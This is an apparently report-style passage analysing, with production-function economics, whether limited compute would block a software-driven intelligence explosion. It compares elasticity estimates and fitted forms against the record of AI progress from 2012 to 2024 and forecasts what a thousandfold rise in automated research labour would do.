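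R → a^(1/ρ) × K

R therefore has a maximum that depends only on compute. At any given level of A, the growth rate of A also has a maximum, because it is proportional to R^λ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster than today software could improve with unlimited labour, assuming equal weights on compute and labour and, in effect, λ = 1. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a weight of two thirds on compute, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share of OpenAI's research spending.

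| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up, a = 1/2 | Maximum speed-up, a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ when ρ is close to zero, and also to the weight. A λ below 1 lowers the ceiling further. With λ = 0.5, the 32-fold ceiling becomes 5.7-fold.

### Three long-run cases

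In the software-only loop, the number of automated researchers is proportional to A while K stays fixed, so human researchers soon make up a negligible part of L. Whitfill and Wu work out the consequences for each range of σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

- If σ is above 1, the labour term eventually dwarfs the compute term, and R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), as in the plain Jones law, and the loop explodes if r is above 1.
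- If σ equals 1, R grows as A^(1−a). The growth rate is proportional to A^((1−a)λ−β), and the loop explodes only if (1 − a)r is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, R levels off at its ceiling. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−β), so it falls unless β is negative.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because then a human workforce of constant size would also produce an explosion.

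These conditions describe the very long run, and a loop with σ below 1 may still accelerate for a while. One percent more labour raises R by

(1 − a)L^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

percent. Growth accelerates as long as this elasticity is greater than 1/r. In the laboratory with equal weights it starts at 0.5, so the loop accelerates at first only if r is above 2. With r = 3, acceleration continues until automated labour has risen 2^(−1/ρ)-fold. That is fivefold for σ = 0.7, 32-fold for σ = 0.83 and about a thousandfold for σ = 0.91. A forecaster who cares about the next few orders of magnitude therefore needs to know how far σ is below 1, as well as whether it is.

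### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by comparing what AI companies bought with what it cost. Compute became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024 and wages did not. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute must be a good substitute for labour. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

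so σ is the slope of a straight line through the data. They fitted this line to their 27 yearly observations, most of them from DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave each company its own constant so that permanent differences between companies would not affect the slope.

The wage figures are most reliable for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, because financial statements for those years give total spending on staff. For the price of compute, Whitfill and Wu used the rental rate, per unit of computation, of the chips each company was probably using at the time.

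This line gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and limited compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried another definition of the compute input. As models get larger, an experiment close in size to the largest models needs more compute. What researchers run short of may be the number of such experiments, which is

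E = xK/T

where T is the compute that the company uses for training and x is the number of smaller experiments that can stand in for one full-sized run. If E replaces K in the CES formula, the line gains a term:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The value of x only changes the constant. With this equation, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

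The same purchases can support both results. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, and companies triple their spending on compute for each dollar of wages. They then use 30 times as much compute per employee. If we count compute as the input, companies have shifted spending towards something that became cheaper, which gives a σ of about 1.5. But if we count frontier experiments as the input, each one now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and companies run only 0.3 times as many per employee. They have shifted spending towards something that became more expensive, which gives a σ of about 0.5.

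The estimates also vary with the sample and the method. In the table, standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with total research compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
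| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

One of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, so their description of all the checks as qualitatively similar is not quite right. At 0.89, research labour and computing power are mild complements, and the feedback loop would die out in the long run. The standard errors may also be too small. A Monte Carlo calculation for the main estimates gave 0.66 instead of 0.34 and 0.42 instead of 0.18.

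The last row addresses a problem of cause and effect. If researchers became more productive for some other reason, companies might both pay them more and give them more compute, and the slope would not measure substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the wage differences explained by general wage levels where each company is based, and the results barely changed. The method still assumes that companies could adjust staff and chips freely at market prices, which is doubtful for companies that were growing as fast as they could recruit.

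It is unclear which definition of compute is better. Whitfill and Wu say the data for total compute are better. But if total compute were the right input, adding T to the equation should not have changed the slope, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10.

The frontier estimate has a more serious weakness. The dataset assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also means that T explains all the movement in K by construction, so the price term can explain only headcount. An estimate near zero therefore shows only that headcount varied little with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which is weak evidence that labour cannot replace experiments.

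### Borrowing estimates from the rest of the economy

Before these estimates existed, Epoch AI argued by analogy that research labour and computing power are complements. In a blog post that Forethought quotes, it pointed out that inputs complement each other in many parts of the economy. Oberfield and Raval (2014), for example, estimated σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a σ of 0.7 would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research.

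Forethought was unsure where the tenfold limit came from. The elasticity condition produces a limit of similar size. With σ = 0.7, equal weights and r = 3, acceleration ends after labour rises fivefold.

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but considers them only weak evidence about AI research. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Studies that cover longer periods also tend to find values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this happens because people need time to invent production methods that suit a new balance of inputs. Automated researchers might invent them in days or weeks.

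The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times. With σ = 0.7 and equal weights, even unlimited labour yields only a fivefold speed-up, so either the guesses are too high or that σ is too low for AI research, and eight guesses are too few to settle which.

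Forethought gives most weight to how plausible the ceilings are. It finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, because very capable researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. Forethought therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

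This inference depends on the weight given to compute. With equal weights, a thirtyfold ceiling corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2. With two thirds of the weight on compute, ρ must be above −0.12 for the ceiling to reach thirty. The judgement about maximum speed comes from reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could argue that the maximum is low.

Another reply is that the formula may have the wrong shape. In a CES formula with a negative ρ, the weakest input limits research. But AI developers can improve software in many ways, such as building tools around a finished model or collecting better data, and some need little compute. If any one of these routes works well with abundant labour, developers can switch to it. Progress would then depend on the strongest route, at least until its gains ran out.

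Values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar forecasts only at first. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies effort by 6 if ρ is −0.2 and by 10 if ρ is 0. A 100,000-fold rise multiplies effort by 20 if ρ is −0.2 and by 316 if ρ is 0. Forethought concludes that compute probably would not block the early stages of an explosion but could well block later ones. It gives a tentative 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

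### The price of fixed compute at σ = 1

Forethought considers the returns to software research comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is zero. Ho and Whitfill (2025) also assume ρ is zero in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

At ρ = 0, labour has a fixed exponent of 1 − a. Ho and Whitfill set a at two thirds, which makes the exponent one third. Doubling labour with compute fixed then raises effort by only about 26%, and every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. Their central estimate for language models, based on paper counts, falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its 90% range falls from 3.2 to just above 1. They conclude that this reduction puts all their estimates below the threshold.

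Guesses about how researchers would cope with less compute give compute a smaller weight. If a tenfold cut would slow them by a factor of 2.5, compute's exponent is log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour. If it would slow them by a factor of three, the exponents are 0.48 and 0.52. Nobody has run this experiment with a whole company. A cut in compute may also slow people down more than an equal increase would speed them up.

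With the growth rates of the shared record, the weight affects the result as follows.

| Weight on compute (a) | Growth of R (e-folds a year) | r | Returns to labour alone, (1 − a)r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.13 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

The loop explodes only if the weight on compute is below 0.13, far less than either estimate. That limit would be higher if past software progress had been faster. If A had grown tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, returns to labour alone would be 1.30 with a compute weight of 0.4 and 0.66 with a compute weight of two thirds.

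Much of the disagreement between the two conclusions comes from how A turns into labour. Davidson and Houlden raise r from 1.4 to about 4, mainly to account for more capable researchers. This increase is slightly less than threefold, so it almost cancels the threefold cut. Accepting both adjustments gives an r of about 1.3, while accepting only the cut gives less than 0.5. The evidence for the increase is indirect, and the cut assumes that companies divided their budgets well.

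### When better software makes experiments cheaper

A CES formula describes how this month's researchers and chips combine into this month's research, but not how earlier discoveries change what those chips can do. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same hardware, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't.

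To include this effect, we can put the CES formula inside the Jones law and replace K with A^κ × K. Each e-fold increase in A then reduces the compute an experiment needs by κ e-folds. The exponent κ is 0 if better algorithms do nothing for experiments and 1 if they help experiments as much as they help automated researchers. The table shows what must exceed 1 for the loop to explode when compute has two thirds of the weight.

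| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r | r | r |
| σ = 1 | 0.33r | 0.67r | r |
| σ below 1 | 0 | 0.5r | r |

When κ is 1, labour and experiments grow together, so it does not matter how well one replaces the other. When κ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, the slower-growing input limits the pace of research. κ may therefore matter as much as σ.

Forethought argues that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that this undermines the whole bottleneck argument. Sceptics reply that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. In that case, better algorithms make the largest models more capable and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion, so, as Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of frontier experiments a company can run stays the same, and κ is 0.

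Forethought suggests that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of the company's compute. It also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen significantly, yet software progress has not slowed down.

The historical record is strong evidence against σ near zero. If labour could not replace frontier experiments at all, research effort would have fallen as those experiments became fewer, and steady progress would have required ideas to get easier to find. The evidence against moderate complementarity is weaker, because research labour grew rapidly over the same period and could have made up for the lost experiments. Extrapolating from small runs is also uncertain, because researchers could easily miss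 algorithmic gains that appear only at large scale.

### When σ itself changes

The constant elasticity in a CES formula is an assumption made largely for mathematical convenience. If σ starts above 1 and falls below it as labour becomes very abundant, the loop could explode for a time and then fizzle. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ for total compute is 2.58 for the whole period but 1.49 from 2020 onwards, as we would expect if σ were falling. But the later estimate has a standard error of 0.67, so the difference could easily be noise. Jones's argument about new production methods suggests instead that σ rises once researchers have had time to reorganise.

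The formula is also symmetric, which makes it hard to believe over a very wide range. A negative ρ limits what unlimited compute can do for a fixed number of researchers, just as it limits what unlimited researchers can do with fixed compute. Suppose AI companies had their present staff but only mechanical calculators. An economist who fitted the formula at that point, with equal weights and σ = 0.7, would conclude that modern chips could speed up their research at most fivefold. The real speedup would be far larger, so at least one of the constants cannot hold over so many orders of magnitude. A ceiling calculated from today's mix of researchers and chips may be wrong for the same reason.

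### Automating one task at a time

The weight a can also represent the share of research tasks that need compute instead of thought. The formulas above hold this share fixed. Task-based models let it change as AI learns to do more of the work, which can raise a ceiling that would otherwise stop progress.

Tadepalli divides AI research into a continuum of tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do a share of them, and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, with σ below 1, so however cheap AI labour becomes, people's remaining tasks hold back the total. But people can also concentrate on those tasks. If the share that only people can do is s, research effort can never exceed

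L × s^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. With his central value of σ, 0.61, this limit is about 6 times what people could do alone when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times at 90% and 134,000 times at 99%. At 90%, people can put ten times as much work into each remaining task, and unlimited AI labour on all the others multiplies the result by another 37.

If AI gets cheaper to run but learns few new tasks, research effort reaches this limit. If AI learns new tasks but gets no cheaper, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread ever more thinly over them. Tadepalli requires two returns, corresponding to these constraints, to exceed 1. Returns to efficiency are the growth of AI labour per unit of compute, divided by the growth of research inputs. Returns to capability are the growth of the human limit, divided by the growth of research inputs.

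Tadepalli estimated how fast the human share shrinks from how long skilled people take on the 96 tasks in METR's time-horizon test. Tasks become rarer as they get longer, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has grown by 1.93 e-folds a year since 2023, and he credits 46% of this growth to better algorithms. From software alone, the human share then shrinks by about 1.2 e-folds a year and the limit rises by about 3, compared with 0.86 for research labour. He therefore gets returns of 3.45, far above the 1.07 for efficiency.

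He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Returns to capability were above 1 in 85% of them, returns to efficiency in 56% and both in 49%. Returns to efficiency were the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome and σ for 2%.

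The small role of σ doesn't settle whether research labour can replace compute, because σ here describes how well research tasks replace one another. Tadepalli says the model leaves out compute for experiments, and the only compute it includes is what runs automated researchers. If a tenth of research tasks were experiments whose cost never fell, the CES formula with σ = 0.61 would cap research effort at 37 times its starting level, even after AI had learned every other task. His growth rate for research inputs also counts only staff. Replacing it with the 1.15 e-folds a year that Ho and Whitfill's figures imply for labour and compute together would lower the returns to efficiency from 1.07 to 0.80.

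Compute need not stay fixed if AI also speeds up chip design and the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, so a sector whose growth would slow on its own can still grow explosively as part of the network.

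In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The same condition lifts the human limit in Tadepalli's model, where any bottleneck eases as AI takes over the tasks behind it. A shortage of experiments would ease only if better software reduced the computing power each one needs or the wider economy supplied more chips.

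## Why do all these forms fit the same record?

Every form reproduces the same record with small errors, even though returns to labour are above the threshold for an explosion in some forms and below it in others. Over the twelve years, A rises by 13.2 e-folds, research labour by 10.8 and research compute by 15.6. All three grow at constant rates, so they are straight lines on a log scale, and an equation with two adjustable constants can match a straight line exactly or almost exactly.

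The fits below are this text's own arithmetic. They use λ = 1 and a steady-growth approximation. On a log scale, the Jones law is

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ + ln R − D

where D is the accumulated difficulty, which is β added up over every e-fold that A has risen since 2012. If the growth rate is the same in two years, the rise in ln R between them must equal the rise in D. The approximation treats the growth rate as the same in every year, so D rises exactly as fast as ln R.

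### Four fits

The simplest fit has a constant β and labour as the only input. D is then β times ln A, so 10.8 = β × 13.2, which gives β = 0.82 and r = 1.22. The approximation is exact here because growth is steady. Any other λ would fit equally well with β scaled to match.

Now let β start at 0.6 in 2012 and rise by 0.033 with each e-fold of A. After x e-folds, the accumulated difficulty is

D = 0.6x + 0.0165x²

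At x = 13.2 this is again 10.8, so A ends at the same level. By then β has reached 1.04, and r has fallen from 1.67 to 0.96, dropping below the threshold of 1 only about a year before the record ends.

The two fits differ most in the middle of the period. By 2018, labour has risen by 5.4 e-folds. Setting D to 5.4 gives x = 7.5, compared with 6.6 under the constant β, a gap of about 0.9 e-folds out of 13.2. The approximation exaggerates this gap because growth isn't quite steady when β changes. If we solve the equation exactly and choose θ so that A reaches its 2024 level, the gap shrinks to 0.6 e-folds. Growth then starts at 0.90 e-folds a year, peaks at 1.29 in the third year and falls back to 0.90 by 2024.

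A plain ceiling barely affects the fit to past data. If the maximum is a thousand times the 2024 level, the factor 1 − A/Amax is 0.999 in 2024, so the ceiling slows growth by 0.1% that year and by a third as much the year before. The fitted β is still 0.82. Even if the ceiling were only ten times the 2024 level, it would have slowed growth by 10% in 2024 and 3% in 2023.

A ceiling on log A at the thousandfold height would have slowed growth much more, by about two thirds in 2024, but a smaller β can make up for nearly all of that. With β = 0.74 instead of 0.82, A starts and ends at the right levels, and under the steady-growth approximation, it is only 0.17 e-folds off the straight line in 2018.

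For the CES form, we can measure labour and compute in units that make both equal to 1 in 2024, and give them equal weights. With ρ = 0, R grows by 1.1 e-folds a year, exactly as fast as A, so β and r are both 1. With a negative ρ, the scarcer input counts for more. Compute was scarcer in the early years, so R grows almost as fast as compute at first and more slowly later. Over the whole record, R rises by 13.8 e-folds if ρ is −0.2 and by 14.4 if ρ is −0.5. A slightly higher β (1.04 and 1.09, respectively) offsets this extra growth.

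A bend in the input series remains. In 2018, ln R is above the straight line between its first and last values by 0.13 e-folds for ρ = −0.2 and by 0.25 for ρ = −0.5. The bend can't be large, because R always grows at a rate between those of its two inputs, 0.9 and 1.3 e-folds a year, for any weights and any ρ.

The table gives exact solutions, again with θ chosen so that A reaches its 2024 level. Halving times are for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Returns to labour alone are the local returns when compute is fixed.

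| Form | β | Returns to labour alone, 2024 | Halving time, 2012–2018 | Halving time, 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponents, labour only | 0.82 | 1.22 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Level-dependent β, labour only | 0.6 to 1.04 | 0.96 | 6.9 months | 8.3 months |
| Plain ceiling at 1,000 times the 2024 level | 0.82 | 1.22 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 1.04 | 0.48 | 7.5 months | 7.7 months |
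| CES, ρ = −0.5 | 1.09 | 0.46 | 7.4 months | 7.7 months |

Returns to labour differ by a factor of more than 2.5, but every halving time is within a month of 7.6 months.

### Comparing the gaps with the measurement error

Every halving time in the table lies well inside the 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months that Ho and colleagues estimated. That interval corresponds to growth of 0.58 to 1.85 e-folds a year, a range more than a thousand times as wide as the ceiling's effect on growth in 2024.

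This comparison is a little unfair, because the interval describes the average rate, and any of the forms could match a different average by changing θ and β. Choosing among them requires knowing how the rate changed over time, and the evidence on that is even weaker. The test by Ho and colleagues for a single change in slope could not rule out modest changes, and a lengthening of the halving time from 6.9 to 8.3 months is modest. Test scores from before 2017 are scarce and the sample is small, which makes a change harder to detect. Their main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, so that near-duplicates would not make the results look too certain, and this left about 180 models for the whole period.

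Figures for past progress differ by more than the fitted forms do. The constant trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The difference is 1.9 e-folds, three times the largest gap between the exact fits. The inputs are also uncertain. If labour had grown by 0.5 e-folds a year instead of 0.9, the labour-only fit would give an r of 2.2 instead of 1.22.

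### Why the gaps are small

There is a general reason why ρ has so little effect on the fit. Kmenta (1967), in *On Estimation of the CES Production Function*, was looking for a way to estimate the CES formula with ordinary regression, which needs an equation that is linear in its unknown constants. He expanded the formula around ρ = 0 and dropped the higher-order terms. In the notation used here, with constant returns to scale, the result is

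ln R ≈ a ln K + (1 − a) ln L + ½ρ a(1 − a)(ln K − ln L)²

(Kmenta defines ρ with the opposite sign.) The first two terms are the Cobb-Douglas form. Only the last term contains ρ, and it depends on the square of the log ratio of compute to labour, which is tiny near the point where we fit the formula. If the ratio moves by 0.1 e-folds and the weights are equal, a ρ of −0.5 changes R by less than 0.1%.

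In the shared record the ratio moves by 4.8 e-folds, so compute per researcher rises about 120-fold. This is a long way, and the squared term does become large, reaching −1.44 e-folds in 2012 for ρ = −0.5. But the change is perfectly steady, so the squared term traces a smooth parabola over time. A parabola is a straight line plus a bend, and β absorbs the straight line. The largest distance between the parabola and the line is a quarter of the total, or

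bend = |ρ| a(1 − a) (change in ln K/L)² / 8

This gives 0.14 e-folds for ρ = −0.2 and 0.36 for ρ = −0.5. The exact values are 0.13 and 0.25, so the approximation is good at ρ = −0.2 and poor at ρ = −0.5. Kmenta likewise found that when one input is ten times as plentiful as the other, the approximation is off by at most 3% at σ = 0.67 and by 6–12% at σ = 0.5.

A shorter record makes the forms much harder to tell apart, because halving the change in the ratio cuts the bend to a quarter. The same arithmetic applies to a β that rises steadily with ln A. The bend in accumulated difficulty is the rise in β per e-fold (0.033) times 13.2² divided by 8, or 0.72. Dividing this by the average β of 0.82 gives the 0.9 e-folds found above.

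Economists faced this problem long before anyone applied these equations to AI. Kmenta tried his method on data for the US non-farm economy from 1947 to 1960. To avoid the problem of inputs rising together, he fixed the weight on capital in advance at 0.519. He estimated σ at 0.67, but the underlying estimate of ρ was 0.49 with a standard error of 0.44, almost as large. A range of two standard errors either way runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 in σ. He concluded that the results gave no evidence against σ = 1. Values of σ at the two ends of that range could lead to opposite outcomes in the software-only loop.

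Detecting a bend would not identify the production function either. Corbo (1976), in *Second-Order Approximations for Estimating Production Functions*, compared the CES formula with a more general one in which the elasticity of substitution changes with the mix of inputs. The two have the same squared term when expanded in the same way. In his numerical experiments, Kmenta's equation almost always approximated the variable-elasticity formula more closely than the CES formula it was derived from, at least for the most common parameter values. Corbo therefore advised against using it to infer anything about a CES function without strong independent evidence that the true function is CES. He also cited simulations by G. S. Maddala and J. B. Kadane in which Kmenta's method did not reliably recover the elasticity of substitution even from data generated by a CES function.

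The forms for AI research overlap in a similar way. Rising β, a ceiling on log A and complementary inputs all make A grow slightly faster than average early in the record and slightly slower later. So does a constant-exponent law that starts above its long-run pace, as Stockfish apparently did. Convincing evidence that progress slowed slightly between 2012 and 2024 would not rule out any of the four.

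### What model selection can do with so few points

Statisticians usually compare equations by how probable each makes the data, with a penalty for every adjustable constant. Under one common rule, the Akaike information criterion, an extra constant is worth having only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. This rule would reject all of the forms, because an equation in which A grows by 1.1 e-folds a year, whatever researchers do, fits the shared record perfectly with a single constant. Nobody believes that research has no effect, so we would have to overrule the criterion on other grounds before we could compare research production functions.

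This problem arises in practice with US productivity. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to 66 years of data, and histories simulated from the fitted law look much like the real one. But a test against the version with λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13, so the data offer little support for the law's mechanism.

Holding back some of the data gives a better test, because a flexible equation can't score well just by matching the data used to fit it. Erdil and colleagues did this with Stockfish, and the version of the law with effort made the held-back 20% of the data about 16 times as probable as the version without it did. But they deliberately chose the cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the data used for fitting. If the jump had been in the held-back data, whichever version happened to allow for more extreme surprises would have scored better. A single event can therefore decide a comparison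 like this, even with 255 measurements. They also found that the assumed pattern of random noise substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r, and theory gives little guidance about which pattern is right.

Ho and colleagues used the method much more heavily, comparing about 90 versions of their equation by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. This was a sensible way to choose how to estimate efficiency from test scores, but versions whose scaling exponents change over time did nearly as well as the best one. Even the output series therefore depends on a choice that the data barely support.

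Good fit can also come from the way researchers built the data. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the equation with frontier experiments explains 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the one with total research compute. Much of this advantage is built in, because the better-fitting equation includes training compute as an explanatory variable, and research compute in these data is a fixed share of training compute. Choosing between the equations by fit would nonetheless lead to the conclusion that σ is about zero.

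If A had instead been measured once a year from 2012 to 2024, with independent errors, the best straight line through those 13 values would miss the curve with rising β by about 0.2 e-folds in a typical year. The Akaike criterion would favour the curve, on average, only if the typical measurement error were below about 0.6 e-folds, a factor of 1.8. The error would have to be below about 15% for the CES form with ρ = −0.5, and far below 1% for the plain ceiling, which no plausible measurement of software progress could achieve. An error below 0.6 e-folds sounds achievable, but language models have no such yearly series. Their record comes mostly from a single estimated slope, so an error in that slope shifts the values for every year together.

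Both methods also test an equation only within the range of the data. Leaving out 2019 and predicting it from 2018 and 2020 tests how well an equation interpolates. No year in the record has labour jumping while compute stands still, so neither method can test what an equation predicts for that case. When two equations fit equally well, preferring the simpler one is a reasonable rule of thumb for the next year or two, but it is not evidence about conditions nobody has observed.

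### Local returns and a global question

Ord argues more generally that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we assume a form for the equation. Whether the curve has an asymptote depends on its whole shape, and an elasticity describes only one part of it. Faster growth in one range can make up for slow growth in another, as long as growth never stops completely.

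In 2018, for example, the two labour-only fits have local returns of 1.22 with the constant β and 1.19 with the rising one, and no existing measurement could separate those values. But if AI systems closed the loop and both equations kept their form, the constant β would lead to an asymptote and the rising β to a surge and then a fizzle. Conversely, a measured r of 0.9 is compatible with an explosion if returns improve at a higher level of A, such as when AI systems learn to do kinds of research that they can't do now.

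Ord shows that small random deviations from the curve usually don't change its long-run behaviour, unless they stop growth. The main problem is uncertainty about the curve beyond the data. This uncertainty is greatest near the borderline, because tiny differences in the equation decide the outcome there and the available measures of AI capability are rough.

Ord would still count a locally measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against, and he suggests also looking at how the elasticity has been changing. In the fit with rising β, β changes by only 0.033 per e-fold, so local returns are a fair guide to the next two or three e-folds of progress if effort grows gradually. They are a poor guide to the next ten, and of very little use for predicting the effects of a sudden change in the mix of researchers and chips. The squared term in Kmenta's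 equation would then grow all at once, and a slowly changing β could not account for it.

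## What does each form forecast when research labour rises a thousandfold?

Suppose that research labour suddenly rises 1,000-fold at the end of the shared record while compute stays at its 2024 level. The results below are this report's own calculations. They assume growth of 1.1 e-folds a year just before the jump, the values of β that fit the record, and λ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

The first step is the immediate speed-up, meaning how much faster A grows on the day after the jump. If labour is the only input and λ = 1, it is simply 1,000. In a CES form with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, abundant labour has to work with the same chips, and research effort rises by a factor of

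[½ + ½ × 1,000^(−0.2)]^(−5) = 0.626^(−5) = 10.4

The second step allows for ideas getting harder to find. If labour then stays at its new level, the solution of the Jones law for constant effort gives the gain in A after t years:

(1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Here g is the growth rate just after the jump. For the law with constant exponents, g is 1,100 and β is 0.818, so one year gives 901^1.22, or about 4,100. The level-dependent and ceiling forms need numerical integration.

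### One year with a thousand times the labour

The last column converts the gain into years of software progress at the old pace of threefold a year.

| Form | β | Immediate speed-up | Gain in A after one year | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | any | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Constant exponents, λ = 1 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 4,100 | 7.6 |
| Ceiling at 1,000 times the 2024 level | 0.82 | 1,000 | 970 | 6.3 |
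| Constant exponents, λ = 0.5 | 0.41 | 32 | 780 | 6.1 |
| CES, ρ = +0.6 | 0.90 | 320 | 610 | 5.8 |
| Level-dependent β | 1.04 and rising | 1,000 | 550 | 5.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 1.00 | 32 | 36 | 3.3 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 1.04 | 10 | 12 | 2.2 |
| CES, ρ = −0.5 | 1.09 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.4 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from total research compute, which corresponds to ρ = +0.6. Their other estimate of the elasticity is near zero, where extra labour achieves nothing, so the same dataset supports both a speed-up of about 320 times and no speed-up at all. With ρ = −0.5 the speed-up is close to its limit of 4, but with ρ = −0.2 it is about a third of its limit of 32.

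The exact fit with rising β has A growing at only 0.90 e-folds a year by 2024. If we start from that rate instead of 1.1, the first-year gain is about 470-fold.

The forecasts of immediate speed-up range from 3.8 to 1,000, but the forecasts of years of progress range only from 1.4 to 7.6, because a burst of progress uses up the easier ideas. With constant effort, the growth rate after t years is g/(1 + βgt). When g is very large, this is close to 1/(βt), whatever the size of the jump. In the law with λ = 1, growth falls from 1,100 e-folds a year to 1.2 by the end of the first year. Half of that year's progress, measured in e-folds, comes in the first 12 days.

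Two forms can also give the same initial speed-up but different growth afterwards. Under both the constant-exponent law with λ = 0.5 and the Cobb-Douglas form, progress is at first 32 times faster than before, but after a year A has risen 780-fold under the first and 36-fold under the second. Growing labour accounts for all past progress in the constant-exponent law, whereas growing compute accounts for more than half of it in the Cobb-Douglas form, and compute stops growing in the test. The Cobb-Douglas form also has a faster-growing input over the past record, so it fits that record only if ideas get harder to find more quickly, which makes the surge die down sooner.

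We also can't tell from the size of the speed-up whether research will reach a hard limit. If compute has two thirds of the weight in the Cobb-Douglas form instead of half, a thousandfold rise in labour speeds up research tenfold, almost the same as in the CES form with equal weights and ρ = −0.2. A further thousandfold rise would bring the total speed-up to 100 in the Cobb-Douglas form but only 24 in the CES form.

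A thousandfold jump is near the low end of estimates of how many automated researchers a large company could run. A 100,000-fold jump, at the high end, would give the following forecasts.

- With constant exponents and λ = 1, the first year brings 12.7 years of progress instead of 7.6.
- In the Cobb-Douglas form it brings 5.3 years instead of 3.3, and with ρ = −0.2 it brings 2.8 instead of 2.2.
- With ρ = −0.5, a workforce a hundred times larger adds only about two weeks of progress.

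The assumption that compute stays fixed matters most in the forms where compute is the bottleneck. If compute kept growing at 1.3 e-folds a year, the first-year gain with ρ = −0.5 would be about 8-fold instead of 4.8-fold. The forecasts of the labour-only forms would not change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company's revenue rises as its models improve, so it can buy more chips, and they regard this as already happening.

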